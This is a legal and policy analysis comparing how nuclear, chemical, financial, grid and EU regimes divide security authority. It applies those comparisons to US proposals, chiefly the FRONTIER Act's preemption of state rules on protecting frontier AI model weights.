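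News reports on the three polls mention no question that asked people to choose between federal and state rules. Supporters of a single federal rule might cite the first two polls because the questions mention the US government, but the Georgia question offered companies as the alternative, not states, and someone who wants the federal government to do more may also want California to continue. People could reasonably want states to be able to set security rules while Congress has none, but not to keep stricter ones after Congress acts, so a useful poll would include a separate question on each.

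## How is authority over security divided in other fields?

Congress has made different decisions about how far states may regulate the security of dangerous or vulnerable industries. It reserved nuclear safety almost entirely for the federal government but let states impose stricter security rules on chemical plants. In finance, it left states enough authority for New York to write cybersecurity rules that national companies have to follow. For the electric grid, the industry drafts security standards and a federal agency enforces them. The European Union (EU) has already divided authority over AI itself between its central institutions and its member countries.

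### Nuclear power

Federal control of nuclear safety began as a government monopoly. After the Second World War, private companies could not own reactor fuel, and much of the science was secret. In 1954, Congress let companies build reactors but required a federal license, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study of past technologies, report that the NRC keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant. The NRC also defines the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, keeps the details secret, and stages mock assaults to test the guards. RAND's security levels for AI are similarly based on the attackers to be defended against.

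States may not set their own radiation limits. Minnesota tried, giving a reactor at Monticello a permit that allowed much smaller radioactive releases than the federal license did. A federal appeals court struck down the state's limits in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year.

But a state may regulate nuclear plants for reasons other than radiation safety. California had banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the ban because California's stated purpose was economic. The state reasoned that a plant with nowhere to put its used fuel might have to shut down, and customers would bear the cost. The same ban would have failed if the state had justified it as protection from radiation.

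Legislators therefore must be careful what they say. In 2013, a federal appeals court struck down laws that could have let Vermont's legislature close the Vermont Yankee plant, because the record showed lawmakers were worried about radiation. The Supreme Court has since given less weight to motives. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), it upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining by 6 to 3 because the federal act does not regulate mining on private land. The mining company claimed the ban was really about radiation, but three of the six justices in the majority objected to searching for hidden motives at all.

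States also keep their power to award damages. Karen Silkwood worked at an Oklahoma plant that made plutonium fuel. In November 1974, tests found plutonium on her and in her apartment, and she died in a car crash days later. A jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages for the contamination. Her employer argued that such a penalty amounted to a state safety rule. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court disagreed, 5 to 4. It recognized the tension in letting a jury punish a company for conduct the state could not regulate, but concluded that Congress had accepted that tension.

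If Congress divided AI security this way, California would lose SB 53, whose purpose is plainly safety, but a California jury could still punish a developer for handling its model weights carelessly. States would lose regulation, the milder and more predictable of their two powers. Developers might not like the result either, since they could follow every federal rule and still owe millions. They also lack the partial protection from that risk that nuclear companies have. Congress caps nuclear companies' liability at about $16 billion, covered by insurance they must carry and a shared fund they must pay into after a serious accident.

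Federal control has given the nuclear industry a single safety regulator with expertise, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). However, Fu and Phillips-Robins note that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, and that critics accuse the NRC of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. Companies that want federal control of AI because they expect light regulation may be disappointed.

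### Chemical plants

New Jersey regulated the security of chemical plants before the federal government did. The state has required certain plants to follow its security practices since November 2005, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Security at Chemical and Petroleum Facilities*. In 2006, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to write national standards. The department's final rules barred states and localities from passing conflicting laws, as Government Executive's *Final chemical security rules impose limits on state laws* (2007) reported.

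Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey then persuaded Congress to protect stricter state rules. The co-chairs of the September 11 Commission and the National Governors' Association supported him, but the American Chemistry Council, which represents the largest producers, strongly opposed the change, according to Claims Journal (2008). The resulting clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *6 U.S.C. § 626*, lets any state or political subdivision, such as a county, adopt a rule "more stringent" than the federal one unless there is an "actual conflict" with federal law.

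The federal program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, applied only to sites that officials classified as high-risk. By 2023, these were about 3,200 of the roughly 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. The standards set goals and let owners choose how to meet them. A plant had to control access to its chlorine, for example, but could decide where to put fences and guards. Federal officials could reject an inadequate plan, a power that state officials lack under SB 53.

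The program's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). Within four months, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that had run the program, estimated that it had been unable to vet 36,000 workers and that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*. Supporters tried to revive the program through the defense bill in 2024, but the House Rules Committee kept their amendment from reaching the floor, according to HS Today's *CFATS Reauthorization Fails to Reach House Floor*. The program had still not been restored three years after it expired, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years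 After Single Senate Objection*.

The remaining federal role is mostly advisory. CISA offers training and guidance to plants that want it, but has cut most of its site visits. GAO found that CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

The plants also lost a service they could not replace themselves. When the program ended, CISA was checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, and it had identified 13 who were on it. The checks cost only about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended offering them to plants voluntarily, but the Department of Homeland Security refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. A state could order plants to run background checks, but it has no terrorist watchlist of its own. AI developers have a similar problem if they want to know whether a job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service.

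New Jersey's security practices rest on state law, so they did not expire with the federal program, though it is less clear how strictly the state has enforced them since. Few other states appear to have built anything comparable, although federal law had long allowed them to. A clause that protects stricter state rules provides a backstop only in states that have them. If Congress had barred such rules in 2007, New Jersey would have had to start again in 2023.

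### New York's cybersecurity rules for finance

New York's Department of Financial Services applies its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, to companies licensed under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws, wherever they are headquartered. The regulation covers health insurers as well as banks, and complying with federal health data rules isn't enough to satisfy it, according to Mondaq's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* (2026). It largely doesn't cover nationally chartered banks, because they operate under a federal license.

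A company covered by Part 500 must assess its cybersecurity risks and base its defenses on the assessment. It must also use multifactor authentication, delete personal data it no longer needs, and notify the department of a serious incident within 72 hours. Each year, senior officials must certify compliance or acknowledge the gaps. Since a 2023 revision, the largest companies have also needed independent audits.

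The department can punish a company for inadequate defenses even if it reports an attack on time. In September 2022, Order Express, a money transmitter, found that ransomware had encrypted just over half of its servers. It told the department promptly, but investigators found that its yearly risk assessment did not adequately cover its own cybersecurity risks and that its policy on software updates left out many of the programs it used, according to National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay $250,000. Order Express is based in Chicago, according to Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses*, so New York in effect set a security standard for an Illinois company.

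Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) calculated that the fine was at least 3.3 percent of the company's revenue. A violation of SB 53 can cost a large frontier developer at most 0.2 percent of its revenue. The department also penalizes late reports. According to Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS* (2026), Delta Dental learned in June 2023 that patient files had been stolen, did not notify the department until December 15, and paid $2.25 million for that and other violations.

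The New York State Department of Financial Services claimed that its regulation "sets the standard nationally" when it announced the Order Express settlement, and the claim has some basis. In 2017, the national association of state insurance commissioners published a model law that drew on Part 500, and its drafters intended that an insurer following New York's rule would also satisfy the model. More than 20 states have adopted versions of the model law. The FTC also drew on New York's regulation when it tightened its data security rule for mortgage lenders and other nonbank financial companies in 2021.

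Part 500 is probably the best evidence that a state can run a demanding security standard for national companies. It doesn't show that the standard prevents many breaches, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. New York had advantages that it lacks with AI. Financial companies already needed its license, and Congress's 1999 law on financial privacy preserves state rules that protect customers better than federal law does. The RAISE Act, by contrast, does not let the department reject a frontier developer's security plan.

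### The electric grid

Power companies have an unusual reason to care about one another's security, since a failure at one can cause blackouts elsewhere. After a blackout in 1965 affected more than 30 million people, the industry created a body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, or NERC, to write voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other industries enforce security, reports that NERC itself asked for legal powers and that Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

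NERC drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but cannot write the standard itself. This arrangement keeps engineers who understand the equipment involved, but gives the industry a good deal of influence. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 federal review that found the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recognized best practices.

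The federal standards cover power plants and high-voltage lines, while states regulate most of the local network that delivers power to homes. In April 2013, gunmen shot at a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. FERC ordered NERC to write a standard for the physical security of the most critical high-voltage substations. California's utility commission did not adopt its own security rules for the local network until 2019. State commissions can also decide whether a utility may charge customers for new fences and software, which gives them influence over local security even when they don't write the standard.

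Federal law lets states act to keep electric service reliable as long as they do not contradict the federal standards. Only New York has an explicit right to require greater reliability than those standards do, provided that its rules do not make service less reliable in other states. Congress could apply a similar test to AI by letting a state require stronger protection for model weights unless its rule weakened security elsewhere. Under that test, a state could require two employees to approve every copy of the weights, but it could not make developers deposit a copy with a poorly defended state office.

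### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. This division resembles the one between development and use in American proposals, but the EU has binding rules on both sides.

The strictest rules on general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. "Adequate" is vague, but it lets the Commission argue that a company's defenses are too weak. California cannot easily do that when a company has followed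 its own plan. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the act. Those that sign it agree to specify which attackers their defenses should stop, including insiders and criminals. They also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. A developer that signed the code may therefore have to report a theft to the European Union that it does not have to report to California. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but it must still comply with the act.

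Member countries generally may not add their own restrictions on developing or selling AI unless the act allows it. The act allows stricter national laws in some areas, such as police use of facial recognition. Member countries also remain responsible for national security, and the act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

The Commission can judge a developer's defenses against foreign spies, although it has no spy agency and depends on what national governments choose to tell it. The EU evidently didn't think that a body must control the intelligence services to set a security standard. American states could make the same argument, but the European example only partly helps them, because the EU also decided that one central body should supervise frontier developers. The arrangement is also little tested, since the Commission gained the power to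 fine these developers only in August 2026.

### Lessons for dividing authority

| Field | Who sets the main security rule? | What may states or member countries add? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A federal commission | Economic rules and damages, but no radiation limits | One regulator can hold up a whole industry |
| Chemical plants | The federal government until 2023 | Stricter rules, unless they actually conflict | The federal program expired |
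| Finance | New York, for companies it licenses | Other states may write their own rules | Penalties can come years after a breach |
| Electric grid | An industry body, with federal approval | Rules for local networks; stricter reliability rules in New York | The industry drafts its own standards |
| AI in the EU | The EU, with the Commission supervising general-purpose models | Little on those models; national security stays with members | Almost no enforcement record |

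Among the American cases, states are almost completely excluded from setting safety rules only for nuclear power, which began as a secret federal program, whereas private companies developed frontier AI. The danger of a technology alone has therefore not been enough to persuade Congress to exclude the states.

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has overridden state rules on new technologies for three main reasons: to protect a national market from conflicting laws, to restrain a single state whose rule might spread, and to use federal expertise. They argue that these reasons make model development the strongest candidate for federal AI rules, since a few companies sell much the same product everywhere, and they suggest starting with national security risks. I think they are right about where Congress should start. They published the study in September 2025, before California had enacted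 SB 53, so they could not consider how similar the three state laws would turn out to be.

Their test for restraining a single state is useful. The state's rule must be out of line with other states' rules, be flawed, and have a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Vermont's 2014 law on labeling genetically modified food met all three conditions. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk, and about half the states were considering similar laws. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker requirement. SB 53 may well become a national standard, but it is hardly out of line, since New York and Illinois have copied it. Its main flaw is that it requires too little.

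Congress can also allow a limited number of standards. In 1967, it took control of car emissions but let California seek waivers to set its own limits. Carmakers adapted to two standards, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. The waivers have proved fragile, since Congress voted in 2025 to cancel several of them, and the state sued. For nutrition labels, Congress wrote the rules in 1990 and let states enforce them but not change them. If it did the same for AI, California's attorney general could sue a developer for breaking a federal security rule, and the developer would have only one set of rules to follow.

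Mitch and colleagues, who focused more on what makes companies comply, found that a successful program needs a capable regulator, clear requirements, independent checks and meaningful penalties. Companies' own assurances were a poor substitute for independent checks. The Defense Department once let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit found that some lacked even multifactor authentication. Federal programs can also run short of staff. The office that enforces medical privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while reported incidents rose.

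The state frontier laws do poorly by this standard. All three have small penalties and let developers write their own requirements, and only Illinois's law includes an independent check. Mitch and colleagues outline four approaches for AI, and the strictest would correct these faults with mandatory standards, inspections, hacking tests run by the government, and the power to suspend a developer's operations. They would give the job to a new institute in the Commerce Department and warn that this approach would cost the industry the most. But they could not say which existing programs produce the best security, because little public data exists. A legislator can borrow their list of elements with some confidence but should not treat any of the programs as proven.

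### Where the analogies fail

A nuclear plant or a chlorine tank stays in one place, but an AI developer may keep copies of its model's weights in several data centers, some of them rented, and its employees may work on the model from home. Two inspectors at one building would miss most of this. Financial regulation is a better comparison, because New York examined Order Express's policies and records without needing to guard its servers.

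Location also affects which states have reason to require more security. GAO cites an estimate that more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a site with high-risk chemicals. New Jersey could reasonably demand more security at its chemical sites than the federal government did because its own residents were the people nearby. Californians aren't obviously in more danger from a stolen AI model than people in Ohio. This weakens the case for letting each state choose its own level of protection, though a state rule can still be useful when there is no federal one.

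Weights are also easier to steal without anyone noticing. If someone takes fuel from a reactor or a drum from a chemical plant, a careful inventory will reveal the loss. A thief who copies a model leaves the original untouched, so an inspector has to look for unusual data transfers and logins. The same is true of stolen financial data, which is another reason to prefer that comparison. But Delta Dental paid its penalty nearly three years after the theft, and Order Express paid almost four years after its attack. Penalties that late may still make other companies more careful, but the damage from a stolen frontier model might be done long before the regulator finished its investigation.

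The third difference is speed. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and New York took six years to make its major revision of Part 500. Frontier models change substantially within months. A model that is little help to an attacker when a legislature passes a law may be a serious danger before the law takes effect, and new models can help attackers defeat defenses that were once adequate. A rule that specifies the kinds of attackers a developer must stop should last longer than a list of required software, but someone has to judge whether the defenses are still adequate.

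AI is easier to oversee in one respect, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while the chemical program had to cover about 3,200 facilities. A small team of inspectors could know each company well and could also ask for a new review when the technology changes. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that in September 2026, New York's financial regulator told banks and insurers that they might have to update their risk assessments when powerful new AI models launch. A frontier law could similarly require a new security review from developers whenever a model becomes much more capable, so legislators would not have to amend the law each time.

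## How would the bills in Congress divide authority?

Since 2025, the main proposals in Congress have narrowed from blocking nearly all state AI laws to blocking a few kinds of rules for developers. The latest outline would displace only state rules weaker than the federal ones. The proposed federal duties have also grown. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them, while the FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would create a regulator with more power over frontier developers than any state office has. But the act's section on state law does not directly address what level of protection a state may require for a developer's model weights.

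### From a moratorium to a bargain

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the campaign for the ten-year moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it and sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium from the budget bill. She argued that Congress should not block state protections before passing its own. The Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz voted for the amendment after the deal collapsed.

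By March 2026, Blackburn was leading the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined preemption of state laws with protections for children, artists and conservative speech (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). In its own legislative framework, published on March 20, the White House asked Congress to displace state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but to leave alone states' general laws, zoning, and rules for their own use of AI. It also opposed a new federal body to write AI rules, preferring existing regulators and industry-led standards. No existing regulator has binding rules on frontier security, so this plan could remove the duties states impose without clearly replacing them.

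On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which offered more in exchange for preemption. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act.

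The draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have established CAISI, the federal testing office, in statute and authorized $100 million a year for it through fiscal 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In exchange, it would have imposed the three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models. The safety plan and audit requirements would have expired with the ban unless Congress renewed them.

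The phrase about development could have covered many state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it might preempt all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office expected the draft to displace California's law on training-data summaries too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year ban. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reported. One signer was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own frontier bill had died in February.

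Opposition in Congress came from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The co-chairs of House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). One of them, Ted Lieu of California, had earlier led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. The draft had four other supporters in the House, two from each party. Two technology trade groups also supported it.

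### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23, the same six members introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers before it.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
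| Large | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register and pay a fee |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether safeguards are adequate |

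The federal bill's spending test covers some companies that the state laws treat as small. A startup that had spent $3 billion on AI over three years but earned only $100 million would need a security plan under the federal bill but not under California law.

The required framework must cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights". "Nonpublic" is clearer than the state laws' "unreleased", because it plainly covers the weights behind a commercial chatbot. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The bill would let the Under Secretary decide whether to require particular defenses or only that each plan describe some.

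Frontier developers would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, including any theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, so a large developer that ignored its own framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. Under the state laws, courts decide whether each day counts separately.

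The verifiers would report at least every six months. If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model or its release. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from most lawsuits. If a verifier carelessly approved weak defenses, a thief stole the model, and people died in the resulting attack, the victims' families could not sue the verifier for negligence under state law. They would have to prove willful misconduct in federal court, by clear and convincing evidence. These limits on lawsuits would displace state law just as a preemption clause would, though they appear in a different part of the bill.

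The Secretary's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That could stop the kind of informal pressure on developers that ARI reported. A developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later challenge a final order in federal district court in Washington, D.C. A person who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

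### A role for state attorneys general

In return, any state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports, the summaries of risks from models that developers use internally, and the verifiers' assessments. California's attorney general could therefore learn of thefts that SB 53 does not require developers to report. An attorney general who opted in could also sue for penalties or a court order when a developer broke the federal rules. Only attorneys general could opt in, so an emergency management agency would have to rely on its state's attorney general to pass on the information.

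The US attorney general could take over such a case. Where feasible, states would have to notify the Justice Department before suing, and a later federal suit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. The state could resume its case only if a court dismissed the federal claims without a binding resolution on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might end a strong state case. But a state could still sue first when federal officials showed no interest, so it would have more than an advisory role.

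### What Section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 would stop states and local governments from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk (including security plans), outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the state laws the clause targets.

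The word "new" makes this less clear. It might mean obligations that a state creates after Congress acts, in which case the three existing laws would survive. Or it might mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case a state could keep an exact copy of the federal rule. The sponsors evidently intended neither result for the three laws they named, and the ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them supports their view. But judges give more weight to a statute's words than to its sponsors' summary, and California would have reason to dispute the sponsors' reading in court.

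Section 9 also covers more companies than the federal duties do, because it defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, whatever its size. If a small company trained a specialized biology model with far less than 10^26 operations, the bill would put no duties on it, yet a state could not make it disclose how it manages the risk of someone using the model to design a pathogen. Newsom gave the danger of smaller models as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, and Section 9 would leave such models largely unsupervised. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could narrow this gap.

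The bill could also leave a period of some months when neither SB 53 nor a federal rule requires a developer to follow a plan. It sets no separate start date for Section 9, which would presumably take effect when the president signed the bill. Developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. The first verifications could come later still, because their deadline depends on when the Under Secretary licenses a verifier. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying Section 9 until the federal duties began.

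The bill would leave several kinds of state law in place. It exempts general laws that do not target AI developers, which should include negligence law and ordinary consumer protection. It also exempts rules for deployers and users, laws that protect minors, and rules for what "State governments" buy or use. If Utah passed Fiefia's bill, the federal bill would probably preempt its public safety plan but not its chatbot provisions for children. The federal bill would probably also preempt New York City's proposal to require outside validation of models, because the preemption clause covers local governments.

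Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act would not expire. It takes less from the states, but it takes it permanently.

### Would a state duty to protect model weights survive?

Suppose a state ordered developers to keep weights on secure servers and have two employees approve every copy. The order would fall outside the three areas that Section 9 lists, because it would not require developers to disclose a plan, hire an auditor or report an incident. The sponsors' summary lists the same three areas and describes the clause as matching preemption to the functions the bill takes over. If Congress had wanted to stop states from setting security requirements, it could have listed them as a fourth area.

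A developer would point to the exception for rules on deployers and users in Section 9(c)(2), which applies only if "no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" with respect to a model's development, training, evaluation or release. A duty to guard weights during training is such an obligation. The developer would argue that this condition shows the whole section is meant to keep states from regulating how companies build models.

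The state has a good answer because the proviso limits an exception, and a law that falls outside an exception is unlawful only if the main rule prohibits it. The main rule in Section 9(b) still covers only three areas. This reading also gives the proviso a sensible purpose, since it stops a state from avoiding the ban by calling a disclosure rule for developers a rule about deployment. The bill also mentions audits of a developer's compliance with "any requirement" on development that relates to catastrophic risk. This implies that such requirements may exist apart from the audit, though they could be federal.

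The state therefore has the better argument from the text, but courts could still find that the federal system displaces the state's rule by implication. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules let carmakers choose among several ways of protecting passengers. Alexis Geier, injured in a Honda without an airbag, argued that the company should have installed one. The Supreme Court blocked her suit, 5 to 4, because a duty to install airbags would have interfered with the choice regulators wanted to preserve. It did so even though the statute contained a clause protecting ordinary lawsuits. If the Under Secretary deliberately let developers choose their own defenses for model weights, a state that required a particular defense would face the same objection.

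*Geier* would not necessarily defeat the state. In 2011, the Court allowed a similar suit over seat belts because preserving carmakers' choice had not been an important aim of the federal rule. Much would therefore depend on the Under Secretary's reasons for the federal rule. The state duty would probably survive if the Under Secretary presented the rule as a minimum and welcomed stronger protection, but it would be at risk of preemption if the Under Secretary presented flexibility as essential to innovation. No published legal analysis appears to examine this question in detail.

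Even a state that won might have trouble enforcing its rule. Section 9 covers assessments "by a person other than its developer", including checks on whether the developer complies with requirements related to catastrophic risk. So the state could not require an outside audit of the weight protections, and a developer would argue that the state could not send its own inspectors either. The attorney general might still learn of a violation from an employee or a federal incident report, and could probably use ordinary investigative powers to obtain records. But the state would usually be investigating after something had gone wrong.

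Section 9 would clearly remove the mild rules that states have passed, such as the duty to publish a plan, but it might leave states free to impose much stricter ones. This could encourage a legislature that lost its disclosure law to issue direct orders about servers and access controls instead, which developers would probably like less. Congress could block or allow such orders by adding a sentence to Section 9.

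### Trahan's floor

Trahan's outline of November 19 would replace this ban with a federal minimum, so more protective state laws would stand. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. The bill's text had not been published by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

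A federal floor would let states set stricter rules, but it would displace more state law as the federal rules get stronger. California's reporting rule has a longer deadline than the FRONTIER Act and covers fewer incidents, so a floor at the Act's level would displace it. New York's and Illinois's rules match the bill's deadline but not its list of incidents, so the floor would probably displace them too. California's whistleblower protections would be more likely to survive, because the July bill has none and Section 9 does not list them.

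Someone would have to compare the laws, but it is still unsettled who. Broadband Breakfast raised this question before the December 1 panel. If the final text named no one, the courts would decide, probably after a developer sued. That could take years, and judges in different parts of the country might disagree. Congress could instead ask an agency to decide, as it did in its 1999 law on financial privacy. An agency would be faster and might know more about security. But if the Under Secretary decided, a White House hostile to state AI laws could influence the decision.

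Whoever decides whether a state law is stricter than the federal one would need to know whether to compare whole statutes or individual clauses. A state might require reports within 24 hours, but only from companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its coverage would be narrower. Comparing whole statutes might keep a weak law in force because of one strong clause, or void a strong clause along with the weak law around it. Comparing clause by clause seems fairer, and it would let the 24-hour deadline stand for the companies it covers while the federal rule applied to everyone else.

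It can also be unclear whether a single provision is "more protective." For example, a rule requiring developers to publish how many people can access a model's weights would inform spies as well as the public. A better test for security rules would be whether there is some evidence that the state rule makes theft, misuse or loss of control less likely.

### One state law under three proposals

Suppose Oregon passes a law for large frontier developers with four clauses. The first requires them to protect model weights at about RAND's third security level, with limits on copying and two independent layers of defense. The second requires them to report any theft of weights to the state within 72 hours. The third requires a yearly outside audit of the protections in the first clause. The fourth allows state agencies to buy only models whose weights have those protections.

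| Oregon's clause | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, Section 9, as introduced | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required level of weight protection | Barred for three years during training; might survive for models on sale | Probably survives, but developers would contest it | Survives if it is stronger than the federal minimum |
| 72-hour report of theft | Probably barred for models in training; uncertain for models on sale | Barred, though the attorney general could opt in to federal reports | Uncertain, because it only matches the July bill's deadline |
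| Yearly audit | Probably barred where it examines development | Barred | Probably survives if it checks a stricter state standard |
| Purchasing condition | Probably survives | Survives for state agencies | Probably survives |

Under the June draft, Oregon could have enforced the first clause only after a model's release, and only if a court accepted that guarding a finished model was part of its deployment. A developer that used a model only within the company would have had a stronger objection, because it had never released the model.

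Under Section 9, Oregon would probably keep its most demanding clause but lose the two that would help enforce it, which require a theft report and an audit. Losing the audit would do more harm than losing the theft report, since Oregon's attorney general could receive the federal version of the report on the same timetable. The federal audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company could pass it while ignoring Oregon's rule, unless it had promised in the framework to obey that rule.

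A floor would reverse much of this. Oregon could show that its audit tested something the federal compliance audit did not. That would be harder to show for the very largest developers, because a federal verifier would judge the adequacy of their safeguards twice a year. Oregon's theft report fixes the gap in the existing state laws, but it would add almost nothing to a federal rule with the same deadline. Trahan's outline sorts state laws into stronger and weaker, with no category for a law that matches the federal one. Oregon could shorten its deadline to 48 hours so that its rule was clearly stronger, but a developer might then spend more effort on paperwork during an emergency.

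The purchasing condition is the most likely to survive under all three proposals. But Section 9 protects purchasing rules for "State governments", and a court might not count Portland as one. The city could argue that a term in its own contract is not a regulation. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "and local" after "State".

### Other proposals

Legislation could also start in the Senate instead of with the House bill. Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have held talks on AI legislation, though no public text appears to have come of them. A 2023 bill by Thune and Klobuchar would have required developers of the highest-risk AI systems to certify their own compliance with federal standards. Cruz supports a broad moratorium, which Senate Democrats have little reason to accept, so any agreement among the three would have to resolve that difference.

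Lieu has proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Mandatory shutdown switches are among the ideas with growing support in both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A federal shutdown requirement would stop states from adopting their own only if the law contained a preemption clause or the two requirements conflicted. Section 9 would raise the same difficulty for a state shutdown rule as for a rule on weights, because a working switch is not a disclosure, an audit or a report.

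In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another bill. Beyer also helped start an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to help write legislation.

### The lame-duck session and the new Congress

Republicans control both chambers until early January. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan listed no further action as of early September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Trahan's outline is therefore best read as a plan for the next Congress.

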